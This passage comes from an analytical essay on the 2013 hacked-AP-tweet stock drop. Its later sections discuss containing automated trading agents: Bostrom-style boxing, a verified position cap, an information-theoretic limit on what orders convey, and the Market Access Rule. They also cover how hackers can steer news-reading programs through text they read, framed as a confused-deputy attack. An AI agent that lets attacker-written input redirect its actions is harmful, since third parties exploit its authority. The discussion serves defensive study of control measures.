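$$q_{i,t}=\alpha_i+\beta_1\,\text{jump}_t+\beta_2\,\text{post}_t+\beta_3\,(\text{speed}_i\times\text{jump}_t)+\beta_4\,(\text{speed}_i\times\text{post}_t)+\ldots$$

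The variable "jump" equals 1 during the 30-second window and 0 otherwise, and "post" does the same for the period after it. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for each broker's usual level of activity, and the terms left out here account for official market makers and random variation. The estimates were −16.51 for $\beta_3$ and 66.25 for $\beta_4$. A typical faster broker scored about 0.70 higher on the index than a typical slower one. Multiplying each estimate by that difference gives the 11.55 fewer and then 46.29 more lots per second mentioned earlier, measured against the slower broker and the baseline.

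The timing was profitable. Passive trades earned about 2 cents less per lot than usual during the window and about 2 cents more afterwards. Across both periods, the faster broker gained an extra 0.79 Canadian dollars per second, slightly more than the 0.71 dollars a typical broker could earn from passive trading in an ordinary second. The extra gain totals only about 111 dollars over 140 seconds. This total excludes any profit from active selling and values the shares at their 13:10:00 prices, before the market learned that the report was false.

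These results show that fast firms reacted quickly, but not what they reacted to. The researchers model a fast trader as one who learns sooner that a share's value has changed. They point out that this information can come from news or from the prices of related securities. A Toronto program could therefore have cancelled its quotes because it had read the tweet or because it had detected the E-mini falling in Chicago.

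The times in the data are too coarse to separate these explanations. If Hunsader was right that high-frequency firms first reacted at 13:08:05, a price-following program still had five seconds of the window to cancel its quotes, which is plenty of time. If Narang was right that the fall began at 13:08:12, the fast firms pulled back before prices fell, and someone or something must have read the tweet. But the window closed only two seconds before Narang's starting time, and the researchers had allowed for the clocks to differ by ten seconds. The exchange also recorded times only to the nearest second, while a program can react to a price change within thousandths of a second.

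The faster broker also passively traded about 3 fewer lots per second during the window in the 1,405 securities whose prices were the same at the end as at the start. A program that tracked only a share's own price would have been unlikely to pull back from a share that wasn't moving. Baldauf and Mollner suggest that fast market makers cancelled quotes as a precaution, because they couldn't be sure which prices the news would affect. The drop in trading suggests that the programs were responding to something outside those shares, which could have been the tweet or a fall in the wider market.

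The study also covers the wrong side of the trade for finding the first seller. The sellers who push prices down are mostly on the active side, meaning that they accept other people's offers to buy. Baldauf and Mollner measured who traded with those sellers and who avoided them. Even a list of the active sellers' brokers would not identify the firms that decided to sell, because each broker may represent many clients.

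### Secret code and missing records

Tero Karppi and his co-author, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, doubt that anyone outside the trading firms can determine whether programs or people sold first. In *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, they argue that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the programs make it difficult to say what caused what. They study the commentary on the crash instead, and describe two kinds of program, one that mines Twitter for information and another that trades. Karppi told R&D World that it is "almost impossible" to know exactly what particular financial algorithms do, because firms keep them secret.

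Karppi was less cautious in LSE's *Humans are losing the battle against social media algorithms*, where he writes that crashes like this one show that predictions drawn from social media "have come to replace knowledge and facts". That would be a strange conclusion if the sellers were mostly people who had read an alarming report from a news agency they trusted.

Researchers can learn a lot about a program without seeing its code, although secrecy is an obstacle. Von Beschwitz and colleagues compared prices before and after the launch of RavenPack's scores and showed that programs were trading on them. An investigator could also identify the first seller without seeing any code, from the time of each order and the name of the account that sent it.

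The 15-second gap, the small number of firms trading on tweets and the much faster reactions of 2020 all suggest, even without those records, that people sold first and price-following programs joined in. A few news-reading programs may also have sold, perhaps after waiting for prices to fall, but nobody has published direct evidence that any did.

To settle the question, an investigator would need precisely timed records of every E-mini order from about 13:07:50 to 13:08:15, and of the orders for large S&P 500 funds. Regulators already had some of the tools. At the same CFTC meeting, the trading firm Tradeworx demonstrated a system it had built for the SEC, which collected data from six data centres and timestamped it to the microsecond using satellite clocks. Analysts could use it to replay the market step by step or check whether the E-mini or a fund had moved first.

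The data that exchanges send out do not name the traders, so the investigator would also need to match each order to an account, which was harder. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, told the meeting that his agency had proposed a rule to identify the owners and controllers of futures accounts but had not yet finalised it. Another participant, Irene Aldridge, suggested tracking firms that repeatedly profited from events like Twitter hacks, to catch people who plant false stories. The same records would help to identify the first sellers on 23 April.

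The exact time of the tweet is easier to recover. Since November 2010, every tweet's identification number has contained the time of posting. Scharnowski gives the conversion:

$$t=\frac{\text{ID}}{2^{22}}+1288834974657$$

The result is the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970. Anyone who has the AP tweet's number could work out to the millisecond when the hackers posted it, even though the tweet is gone.

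If the first orders came from a program, the last step would be to check the firm's own logs, which might show when the tweet arrived, how the program scored it and when it sent an order. An order sent after the tweet arrived but before any price moved would be strong evidence that the program reacted to the text. If the program used both text and prices, the firm could rerun it on that day's data, with and without the tweet, and compare the orders. Only the rerun requires the secret code that Karppi and Crawford are worried about, and the firm could do it without showing the code to outsiders.

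On 1 May 2013, Firstpost's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack, US regulator says* reported that officials were looking at the role of high-speed traders. Neither the CFTC nor the SEC appears to have published findings about who sold first.

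## Was the fall a malfunction or a reasonable response?

US share prices fell about 1% on a false report, regardless of who sold first. By 13:13 everyone knew the report was false, which makes the fall look like a malfunction in hindsight, but traders at 13:08 couldn't know that. A fairer test is whether buyers and sellers could still find each other while prices fell, and whether the lower prices made sense to people who had only the tweet to go on.

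### No gaps, but fewer quotes

At the CFTC committee meeting, Bryan Durkin of CME, which runs the E-mini market, argued that trading had gone well. The price fell in small steps, with some upward moves and no gaps. A gap is a jump to a much lower price with no trades in between, so a seller caught in one gets a far worse price than the last one on the screen. The E-mini moves in steps of a quarter of a point, so the fall from 1573 to 1557 covered 64 steps in about two minutes, or roughly one every two seconds. CME's automatic brakes, which mainly respond to gaps and very sudden drops, did not stop trading. Chuck Vice of ICE, another exchange group, described a similar experience. John Lothian thought the fall was mild: "It only moved one percent, which is pretty good considering."

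Others described a market in trouble. One futures trader called it "pure chaos", according to The Fiscal Times. Eric Hunsader told Fortune that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. Businessweek reported that high-frequency firms backed out as prices fell and that liquidity dried up. The Reformed Broker complained in a blog post that day, *I Survived the Flash Crash of ’13* (2013), that trading programs provide "a glass of water in a monsoon" and then stand aside when someone needs them to buy.

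Both descriptions can be true, because they concern different markets and different measures. Durkin was talking about completed trades in the E-mini, one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world. Each contract is worth $50 per index point, so the 620,000 contracts that Reuters counted between 13:09 and 13:12 were worth about $48 billion. Some of the worst reports came from other markets. Traders in bond futures told Reuters that spreads widened sharply, and a gold trader withdrew all his quotes. Even so, more than 180,000 futures contracts on ten-year government bonds changed hands in the same three minutes. The average spread on the Toronto fund rose by less than a tenth of a cent.

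Hunsader's 20% is hard to interpret because Fortune does not specify which market he measured or what he counted. Completed trades can't have dried up in the E-mini, since so many contracts were changing hands. He may have meant quotes, in which case his figure fits Durkin's account quite well.

Suppose buyers are waiting to take 1,000 contracts at every step of the price. A sale of 5,000 contracts uses up five steps. If the buyers cancel a fifth of their quotes, only 800 contracts are waiting at each step, and the same sale uses up a little more than six. The price falls about a quarter further than it would have, but it still passes through every step. By this rough estimate, losing a fifth of the quotes would explain about 3 points of the E-mini's 16-point fall.

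Liquidity can fall much further in one market than in a related one. In March and April 2025, the quotes within ten steps of the best E-mini prices collapsed, while the liquidity of US shares fell more modestly, according to Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*. Global Trading averaged its measurements over 15 minutes, which would hide most of a 20-second retreat, so the choice of interval can determine whether liquidity seems to have "disappeared".

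Durkin had an obvious reason to call his own market orderly, but anyone with the trading records could have disproved his claim if there had been a gap, so his account of the E-mini is probably right. It doesn't show that bond or gold traders could buy and sell as easily, or that the quotes stayed in place.

### The crash of May 2010

Many people compared the episode with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow lost about 1,000 points, or roughly 9%, before recovering. It lost more than 600 of those points in a few minutes. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, trading firms withdrew their offers to buy during both falls, and automatic sell orders made both steeper. Hunsader thought the firms withdrew even faster in 2013.

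The case for a malfunction is much stronger for the 2010 crash than for the 2013 fall, because the causes were very different. Baldauf and Mollner call the 2010 crash endogenous, meaning that it came from inside the market, and note that the collapse and rebound took about half an hour. US regulators blamed a large automated sell order in the E-mini, which met too few buyers. No single report could explain a fall of that size, so a denial could not have ended it. In 2013, prices fell in response to a report, by an amount that many people found believable for such news, and began to recover when reporters denied it.

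### Who lost money

Even if the market worked well overall in 2013, some investors lost out, most clearly those with stop-loss orders. These are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. Investors use them to limit their losses, but the orders are triggered whatever the reason for the fall.

Suppose an investor owns one E-mini contract and has set a stop-loss order at 1560. The price falls, and the order sells the contract at 1559. A few minutes later the price is back at 1573, so buying the contract back would cost 14 points, or $700, more than it sold for. The investor has lost that money without having heard of the tweet. Waiting for a lower price would not have helped much that afternoon, since the S&P 500 finished the day up 1.04%.

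Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, raised this problem at the meeting. In his written statement, *Meltdown Moments* (Chilton, 2013), he said that some people "lost money and then couldn't get back in". The market stayed open, so they could buy again, but only at a price that made the loss permanent. Chilton also thought high-frequency traders had probably made money both as prices fell and as they recovered, but he gave no figures. In the Toronto study, a fast broker gained 111 Canadian dollars, which suggests the sums were small, though that figure leaves out the entire recovery.

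Slower market makers are a less obvious case. Those who bought too early in the fall got their money back if they held on until 13:13, but not if they panicked and sold near the bottom. Panic would have been understandable. Art Nolan, a broker on the trading floor in Chicago, told Reuters that a trader who owned stocks could lose three months of income "in a matter of minutes".

Hunsader told Fortune that small crashes like this one ruin nobody but leave "a lot of paper cuts". He thought many of these fell on mutual funds, which carry out large orders slowly throughout the day. His description seems about right for a fall that reversed within five minutes. Other false reports have taken longer to correct, and a longer delay gives more people time to sell at the wrong price.

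### How much belief a 1% fall implies

Cliff Lewis, a member of the CFTC's committee, asked what price movement would have been reasonable if there really had been an explosion at the White House. He didn't have an answer, and without one we can't say whether a 1% fall was too much.

The following calculation is an illustration. Suppose a real attack would have lowered share prices by 5%. If investors think there is a probability *q* that the report is true, a fair price is lower by *q* times 5%. A fall of 1% therefore implies

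$$q=\frac{\text{actual fall}}{\text{fall if the report is true}}=\frac{1\%}{5\%}=20\%$$

On these numbers, the market price at 13:10 was about right for someone who thought the tweet had a one-in-five chance of being true.

The answer depends heavily on the 5% figure, which could be replaced by a wide range of figures from past attacks. The magazine Financial History (2020) collected the market's reactions to attacks on presidents. The table below lists several of them alongside the first day of trading after the attacks of September 2001, when the S&P 500 fell 4.9%. The last column shows how likely investors must have thought the AP tweet was to be true if they expected a fall of the same size. The calculation uses the S&P 500's drop of 14.6 points, or 0.93%, from Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013).

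| Event | Fall in US share prices | Implied belief in the AP tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting of McKinley, 1901 | 6.2% | 15% |
| Attacks of September 2001 | 4.9% | 19% |
| Shooting of Garfield, 1881 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Shooting of Kennedy, 1963 | 2.8% | 33% |
| Attempt on Franklin Roosevelt, 1933 | 2.0% | 47% |
| Attempt on Ford, 1975 | 0.47% | over 100% |
| Shooting of Reagan, 1981 | 0.25% | over 100% |

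A figure over 100% means that the market fell further in 2013 than even complete belief in the tweet would justify. Prices hardly moved when a gunman seriously wounded Reagan, so if that is the right comparison, the market overreacted badly in 2013. *What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1988) also found that the market's responses to major political and world events were relatively small.

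But the tweet reported two explosions in the White House and an injured president. Eight days after the Boston bombs, most people would have taken that as a terrorist attack on the government, possibly with more to come. The attacks of 2001 are a closer comparison, although they were far more destructive than anything in the tweet. Pearl Harbor is another, and share prices fell by about 5% after it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Stock Market's Response to Dramatic Historical Events*. A president's health alone can also matter more than the Reagan case suggests. A 1963 White House economic memo, kept by the SEC Historical Society, records a fall of about 6.5% after Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, though the market recovered two-thirds of that within two days. So 3% and 5% are both defensible guesses.

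There are other reasons not to take the 20% literally. Some of the fall came from stop-loss orders and missing quotes rather than belief in the tweet. If a fifth of the quotes had gone, the same selling in a normal market would have lowered prices by only about 0.8%, which implies a belief of 16%. The 20% could also be too low, because prices may not have finished falling. According to Financial History, the drop after Kennedy's shooting took about 37 minutes and ended only because the exchange stopped trading. The denials of the AP tweet came after a little over two minutes. If they had come ten minutes later, prices might have fallen much further.

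One chance in five may have been too high, since some readers had grounds for doubt. Emmett Kilduff of Eagle Intel, a firm that analysed social media, told Reuters that the AP writes "President Obama" or "Obama", never "Barack Obama", and that the tweet's capitalisation was wrong. No other news outlet had the story. False stories of this kind were also an old problem. Michael Gorham, who had worked at CME for 18 years, told the committee that it wasn't uncommon for rumours of the president's assassination to circulate a couple of times a year.

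A trader who gave every such rumour a 20% chance of being true would have lost a lot of money. But those rumours passed between traders by word of mouth, while this one came from the verified account of a news agency that almost never reported explosions that had not happened. Someone who saw only the tweet could easily have put the probability well above 50%, which is higher than the fall in the market implied.

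### Selling at once or waiting

Even a trader who seriously doubted the tweet could have had good reason to sell before checking it. Firms that scan social media for investors faced the same choice, according to Carrier Management. Ignoring the tweet would have made their clients late to react as the market fell, but selling immediately may have been worse.

A second illustration shows where the balance lies. Suppose again that a real attack would lower prices by 5%, and that they have already fallen 1% when a trader sees the tweet. If she sells at once and the report is true, she gains the remaining 4%. If it is false, prices recover and she loses 1%. Her alternative is to wait for confirmation. By the time it arrives prices will have fallen 4%, so only 1% is left to gain, but she loses nothing if the report is false. With *q* as the probability that the report is true, her expected results,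 in percent, are

$$\text{sell at once: } 4q-(1-q)=5q-1$$

$$\text{wait: } 1\cdot q+0\cdot(1-q)=q$$

Selling at once is better when 5*q* − 1 is greater than *q*, or when *q* is above 25%. At 50%, selling at once is worth 1.5% on average and waiting is worth 0.5%. At 20%, selling is worth nothing and waiting is worth 0.2%.

The threshold is low enough that a trader who follows this rule can be wrong about three such reports out of four and still do as well as someone who always waits. Techdirt's *Fake Tweet And Algorithmically Twitchy Financial Markets Lead To Market Swing* makes the same point without the arithmetic, suggesting that people who try to be first will sometimes lose money and "maybe that's perfectly reasonable".

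The threshold also depends on how far prices have already fallen. Under the same assumptions, it is 12.5% after a fall of 0.5% and 50% after a fall of 2%. It is close to zero before prices move, because a seller who turns out to be wrong can buy back at about the same price and loses only the cost of trading. The first people to see an alarming report therefore have almost no reason to check it. Each further drop requires sellers who are more convinced that the report is true, until there are none left.

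After a 1% fall, a buyer gains 1% if the report is false and loses 4% if it is true, so anyone who thinks the report is less than 20% likely to be true should buy. This helps explain how so many contracts changed hands in three minutes. Traders who believed the report were selling to traders who doubted it, and both could have been acting sensibly on their beliefs.

### Sensible traders and an unchecked report

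Traders can sell without finding out whether a bomb has gone off. If most of them put the probability above the threshold for selling, prices fall, and the fall can be as large as their beliefs justify, even though those beliefs may all be based on the same twelve-word tweet. Larry Tabb told the committee that people can't be sure whether something is a rumour while they are trading on it, and that prices start to rise only when it turns out to be false.

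The fall itself can also mislead people. A trader who doubts the tweet may see prices drop and conclude that others have confirmed it. But prices would drop whether or not the tweet was true, because other people have read it too, so the drop is almost no evidence about the White House. A trader who treats it as a second source counts the tweet twice, and may sell when she would otherwise have waited. That is no longer reasonable, although it is an easy mistake to make in two minutes. Nolan said that his customers had all seen the AP report and were calling for confirmation, so at least some people looked for better evidence than the price drop.

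*False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals* (Dugast and Foucault, 2014) models this choice. Speculators can trade on news immediately, at the risk that it is false, or check it first, at the risk that the price has already moved. More of them trade immediately when the news is usually reliable and when fast trading is cheap. Making fast trading cheaper helps prices reflect information better, but it also makes large moves that quickly reverse more common. In this model, episodes like the one in 2013 are a side effect of the fast trading that makes prices more accurate.

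The result about reliability explains much of the reaction to the AP tweet, which would have caused less trouble if it had come from an account with a poor record. Traders have good reason to act without checking when a source is nearly always right, so when it is wrong, many of them act on it together.

Checking a report can still be profitable, because anyone who learns that it is false while prices are down can buy at a low price. *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2016) examines more closely whether enough people will check. In the revised model, a raw signal about an asset is correct with probability θ and is otherwise noise. Speculators can buy the raw signal and trade on it in the first period, or buy a checked version and trade in the second. When θ is below one half, those who wait tend to trade against the first price move, as the people who bought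 after the denials did.

The model also predicts that more people will trade on raw signals as these become cheaper, as they did when tweets began to flow into trading systems. When a raw signal is correct, the price then already reflects it, leaving less for the checkers to earn. When it is noise, there are more mistakes for them to profit from. Unless the raw signal is very unreliable, with θ below about 0.29, the first effect is always larger and fewer people pay for checking. If raw signals become cheap enough, demand for checked ones can suddenly drop to zero.

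The model has only two rounds of trading. Checking the AP report about the White House also took almost no effort in 2013, because reporters were in the building and denied it. A false report about a remote pipeline or a small company's accounts would be harder to check, and fewer people would have a reason to try.

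## The case that an agent confined to orders is contained

A news-reading program that treated the AP tweet as true could have sold shares or futures, and perhaps bought gold. It could not have closed an airport, moved troops or repeated the report to anyone, whereas people in the right jobs who believed the tweet could have done all of those things. Some AI safety researchers consider a short list of possible actions an important source of safety, because it works even when the system is badly wrong about the world.

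### Safety from a short list of actions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways to control a very capable AI system, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site. Capability control restricts what the system can do, and the other method restricts its goals. IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists his four kinds of capability control. Boxing limits the channels through which the system can affect the world, incentive design gives it reasons to behave well, stunting limits its abilities, and tripwires shut it down if it shows signs of danger.

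A program that can only place, change and cancel orders is in a box. Bostrom worried about systems intelligent enough to escape their boxes. A program that adds up word scores does not plan, so it should be much easier to contain.

An agent that can only place orders is also easier to contain than one that can communicate in words. *Thinking inside the box*, which Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in 2012, examines an AI that acts only by answering questions and finds that even such a system is hard to control. One difficulty is that people act on the answers, so the system can influence anything its readers can. An order to sell 30 contracts can't persuade anyone to evacuate a building, although other traders may draw conclusions from the price.

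In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI could consist of many services that each perform a bounded task, with no need for a single agent that pursues open-ended goals. He also argues that such a service can safely know a great deal. For example, machine translation works better with broad knowledge of history, sport and chemistry, but it still only turns one piece of text into another. By the same reasoning, a news-reading program could read all the world's news and still only turn text into orders.

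The comparison with translation isn't perfect. Drexler expects optimisation to reduce risk when a task has limits in space, time and scope, and when the system is penalised for its resource use and side effects. A trading program pays for its capital, but profit has no natural upper limit, and the program pays nothing when its sales lower the value of other people's shares. Drexler warns that "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations" with broad knowledge could create enormous risks. On his terms, a trading program needs caps on how much it can trade as well as a short list of actions.

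### A guarantee that ignores what the program believes

Moon and Varshney (2026) give the most exact recent version of the argument in *Containment Verification*. They treat the AI as a procedure that might return any action, and prove that the software around it lets through only permitted effects. Since the proof covers every action the AI could choose, it holds however capable the AI is and whatever it is trying to do. They compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when operators lose control, whatever the cause. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents, and had a computer check the proof.

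The same reasoning works for a cap on a trading program's position. Let *p* be the number of contracts it holds, which is negative if it has sold short. Let *b* and *s* be the numbers of contracts in its unfilled orders to buy and sell, and let *C* be the cap. A separate piece of software checks each new order and rejects it unless, with that order included,

$$p+b\le C \quad\text{and}\quad p-s\ge -C$$

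When someone fills a sell order, *p* and *s* fall by the same amount, so *p* − *s* stays the same and *p* + *b* falls. When someone fills a buy order, *p* + *b* stays the same and *p* − *s* rises. Cancelling an order only leaves more room. If both conditions hold at the start, they therefore hold after every step, and the position never goes beyond *C* in either direction. The proof doesn't depend on what the program has read, so it holds for a true report, a false one or gibberish.

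The checking software cannot enforce a rule against selling on false reports, because it can check the size and price of an order but not whether a bomb has gone off. Moon and Varshney accept this limit and leave properties such as truthfulness outside their guarantee. They also assume that every effect the AI can have on the world passes through the software they have checked. A cap on orders alone would not have contained a program that used StreamBase's connector, which could also send tweets.

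Other recent work supports the approach with less mathematics. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) surveys several systems that check an agent's actions against fixed rules. One of them, Progent, checks the name of each tool an agent tries to use and the details the agent supplies, which for a trading program would include the size and price of an order. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) compared restricted and unrestricted versions of an agent on 25 business tasks. The restricted version completed 23 with no unsafe actions, while the unrestricted version completed 17 and twice changed the wrong record. The test was small, but it suggests that restrictions don't always make an agent less useful.

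Restricting an agent's actions often has a drawback, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as a loss of generality. A trading program that can only place orders loses little except the ability to check a news story, because trading requires nothing else.

### The limit in money

Take a program that trades the E-mini with a limit of 30 contracts per order and a cap of 300 contracts on its total position. At $50 per index point, 300 contracts were worth about $23.6 million just before the fall. The program's loss on one mistaken trade is

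$$\text{loss}=\$50\times\text{contracts}\times\text{points the price moves against it}$$

The program could have lost at most $240,000 on one sale on 23 April, by selling all 300 contracts at the low of 1557 and buying them back at 1573 ($50 × 300 contracts × 16 points). A loss of that size would have been unpleasant for the firm but would not have threatened anyone else.

The cap limits the program's position at any one moment, but the program could make the same mistake again an hour later. To limit total losses, the firm also needs a rule such as stopping the program for the day once it has lost $500,000. The final loss could still exceed that amount, because the price can keep moving while the program closes its position.

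The effect on other people depends on how far the program's sales lower the price. If buyers are waiting to take 1,000 contracts at each quarter-point step, as in the earlier example, a sale of 300 doesn't use up the first step. If nine-tenths of those quotes have gone, the same sale uses up three steps and lowers the price by 0.75 points, or about 0.05%, which is about a twentieth of the fall on 23 April.

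A fall of 0.05% would still take about $7 billion off the paper value of the S&P 500, roughly 300 times the program's whole position. The cap therefore doesn't limit the effect on others as directly as it limits the firm's own loss. But only people who sold in those few seconds would actually lose money, about 50 cents on every $1,000 of shares. This calculation leaves out programs that sell when the price falls, which could make the fall larger.

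### The limit in information

A second limit is on how much of a message can get through the program. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely possibilities. If *M* is the message, *A* the program's order and *P* the later price, then the mutual information *I*(*M*;*P*) is the average number of bits that someone who sees only the price can learn about the message.

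If the message can affect the price only by changing the order, then a result called the data-processing inequality applies. It states that no later step can add information about the message that an earlier step has lost. So

$$I(M;P)\le I(M;A)\le \log_2 N$$

where *N* is the number of different orders the program can choose from.

The program in the example can buy 1 to 30 contracts, sell 1 to 30, or do nothing, which makes 61 choices. Each decision therefore carries at most 5.9 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 61. If the program can also choose among 20 limit prices for each order, it has 1,201 choices and the maximum rises to 10.2 bits. With 61 choices, a program that decides once a second could pass on up to 356 bits in a minute.

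The AP tweet had 71 characters, or 568 bits in ordinary computer text. An agent that could post messages could have repeated all of it. A trading program could have passed on at most about 6 bits with its first order, and someone watching the price could not have told from that order whether the news was a bomb, a bankruptcy or a bad jobs figure. The program is therefore almost useless for spreading a rumour or sending detailed instructions to another system, although a single bit is enough to decide whether to sell.

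The false tweet also affected prices that day through the many people who read it. The inequality limits only what a program adds to that effect.

### The Market Access Rule

All of these limits depend on someone outside the program enforcing them. For US shares, that is mainly the job of the broker that connects the program to the exchange. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply by July 2011, so it was in force when the AP tweet appeared.

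Before the SEC's market access rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks, an arrangement called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

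The rule requires brokers' systems to block any order that exceeds a preset credit or capital threshold or looks like a mistake, such as a duplicate or one priced far from the current quote. Only authorised people may use the connection, and the broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a customer can't raise its own limit during a crisis. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that it complies.

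These checks would limit the size of a mistaken sale but rarely prevent it. An order to sell a normal number of shares at close to the current price doesn't look like a mistake, even if the reason for it is a hoax.

The rule also works only as well as each broker applies it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the industry body that supervises US brokers, lists common failings. Some firms set unreasonable thresholds, and some exempt certain types of order. Others use several separate control systems and never check the total, so a customer with a $10 million limit on each of three systems could trade $30 million. FINRA also describes good practice, including checks on how far a series of small orders is moving the price. Those checks come closest to limiting a program's effect on other people.

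The SEC's rule covers shares, options on them, exchange-traded funds, debt securities and some other products, so it would apply to a program that sold a fund tracking the S&P 500. It does not cover futures on a broad share index, such as the E-mini. Exchanges and clearing firms apply separate limits to those futures.

The Market Access Rule remains in force. In June 2026 the SEC proposed a large rollback of its other trading rules, including Rule 611, which aims to stop exchanges from completing trades at worse prices than are available elsewhere. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) mentions "conforming changes" to related provisions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), these include changes to the Market Access Rule, because its text refers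 to the rules that would be removed. The proposal would update those references and leave the pre-trade limits in place.

One weakness of capability control, according to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, is that someone less careful may build an unrestricted system and overtake the restricted one. A trading firm with strict limits could similarly lose business to a reckless competitor. In US share trading, a rule helps with this by requiring every broker, including the competitor's, to apply limits.

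### Many programs and one report

The main objection is that a cap on each program does not cap their total. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends spending caps and other nested limits for AI agents, but it also warns of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

With 1,000 contracts waiting at each step and no new buyers, pushing the E-mini down the 64 steps it fell in 2013 would take sales of 64,000 contracts. About 213 programs could do that without any of them exceeding a cap of 300. If each one made an unrelated mistake, buying or selling at random, most of the orders would cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of 300 × √213, or about 4,400 contracts, enough to move the price about one point. If all 213 read the same false report and sold, the price would fall 16 points.

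The limit on information does not limit how much the programs sell together. If the programs are identical, all of them together pass on no more bits than one does, but they sell 213 times as much. Programs that differ can also sell at the same time, because firms that subscribe to the same news service receive the same scores at the same moment. Programs that never saw the report can also react to the selling, as high-frequency systems did in 2010, according to LSE.

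The fall in 2013 is not a good example of this, since people probably sold first. The objection becomes more serious as more firms use programs to read the news.

Defenders of containment can answer that market-wide limits, not individual caps, are meant to limit the total. Circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far or too fast, apply whatever the cause and however many programs are involved. According to IT Brew (2025), US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Bostrom's book gives an example of such a limit working during the 2010 crash, when an automatic brake halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds, after which prices steadied and soon began to recover.

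This answers the fear of an unlimited collapse well, but the first of those pauses is triggered only by a fall seven times as large as that of 23 April 2013. A defender who relies on it has to accept that a false report could sometimes move the whole market by several percent before anything stopped it.

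## The case that wider inputs weaken the containment

The hackers who took over the AP's account posted one sentence and, within minutes, set off selling from other people's accounts. They needed no money, broker or trading account of their own. People probably placed the first of those sell orders, but a news-reading program could have turned the sentence into orders without a person there to doubt it. Less than a year earlier, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a roughly similar crash. According to Fortune, he expected hackers to plant a fake story on a major media website and retweeting bots to spread it.

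The argument against containment has four steps:

1. A news-reading program's orders depend on the text in its sources.
2. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can therefore change its orders.
3. The writer doesn't need the account, the capital or the exchange access that the program uses.
4. Every added source brings in more people who can write to it, legitimately or by theft.

So a firm may know exactly what its program can do and have little idea who can make the program do it.

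None of this breaks the cap on the program's position. Moon and Varshney's proof covers any action an AI might choose, including one a hacker has in effect chosen for it, and a program limited to 300 contracts still can't hold more. But a firm that sets its cap with occasional, unrelated mistakes in mind may not have allowed for a hacker who picks the worst moment and sends the same sentence to every program at once. A hacker with a trading account can also profit. Selling 100 E-mini contracts short at 1573 and buying them back at 1557 would have earned $80,000.

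### The confused deputy

In computer security, this fault is called the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in one of Tymshare's directories, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory.

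One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. Hardy points out that the code was correct when the engineers wrote it and became wrong only when they gave the compiler the extra permission. After that, the compiler acted with authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and had no way to keep the two separate.

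Hardy's remedy is a token called a capability, which identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and customers would supply their own for the output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could no longer make the compiler write to it. The trading equivalent would be an order that draws on the account of whoever wrote the news story. That would have stopped the hackers, but it would also stop every news-reading program from trading, because reporters don't provide accounts to trade from.

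*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) shows that capabilities fail in a case much closer to a news-reading program. The paper first defines a program as safe if, for everything an attacker might want to change, either the attacker's input makes no difference to the final result or the attacker could produce that result directly. A program that sold on the AP tweet would fail both tests, because the hackers' words changed the order and the hackers could not have placed it themselves.

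In one of their examples, a trusted program reads a true-or-false value from a place the attacker can write to and, depending on the value, writes 41 or 42 to a place the attacker can't. If the two numbers were "sell" and "hold", this would be a news-reading trading program. Capabilities don't prevent this, because the attacker never names a forbidden file. The program already has permission to write to the protected place, and the attacker only influences what it writes.

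Rajani and colleagues' stronger defence is to track where every value came from. Simple tracking isn't enough because it follows only copied data, and the number 41 was already in the program, just as an order to sell 30 contracts contains none of the hackers' text. Full tracking also records what influenced the choice between the two numbers, and the researchers prove that it prevents every attack of this type in their model.

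Full tracking, if applied strictly to a trading program, would block every order based on outside news. Rajani and colleagues allow for legitimate influence by letting the programmer "endorse" parts of a program. For example, a customer who submits a longer piece of code should get a larger bill, so the part that calculates bills is exempt. A news-reading program would need a similar exemption for its central task. The comparison with Hardy's compiler is therefore imperfect. Tymshare never meant customers to write to the billing file, but a trading firm does mean the AP to influence its orders, and its mistake is to treat whoever controls the AP's account as the AP.

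### One bit can move any sum

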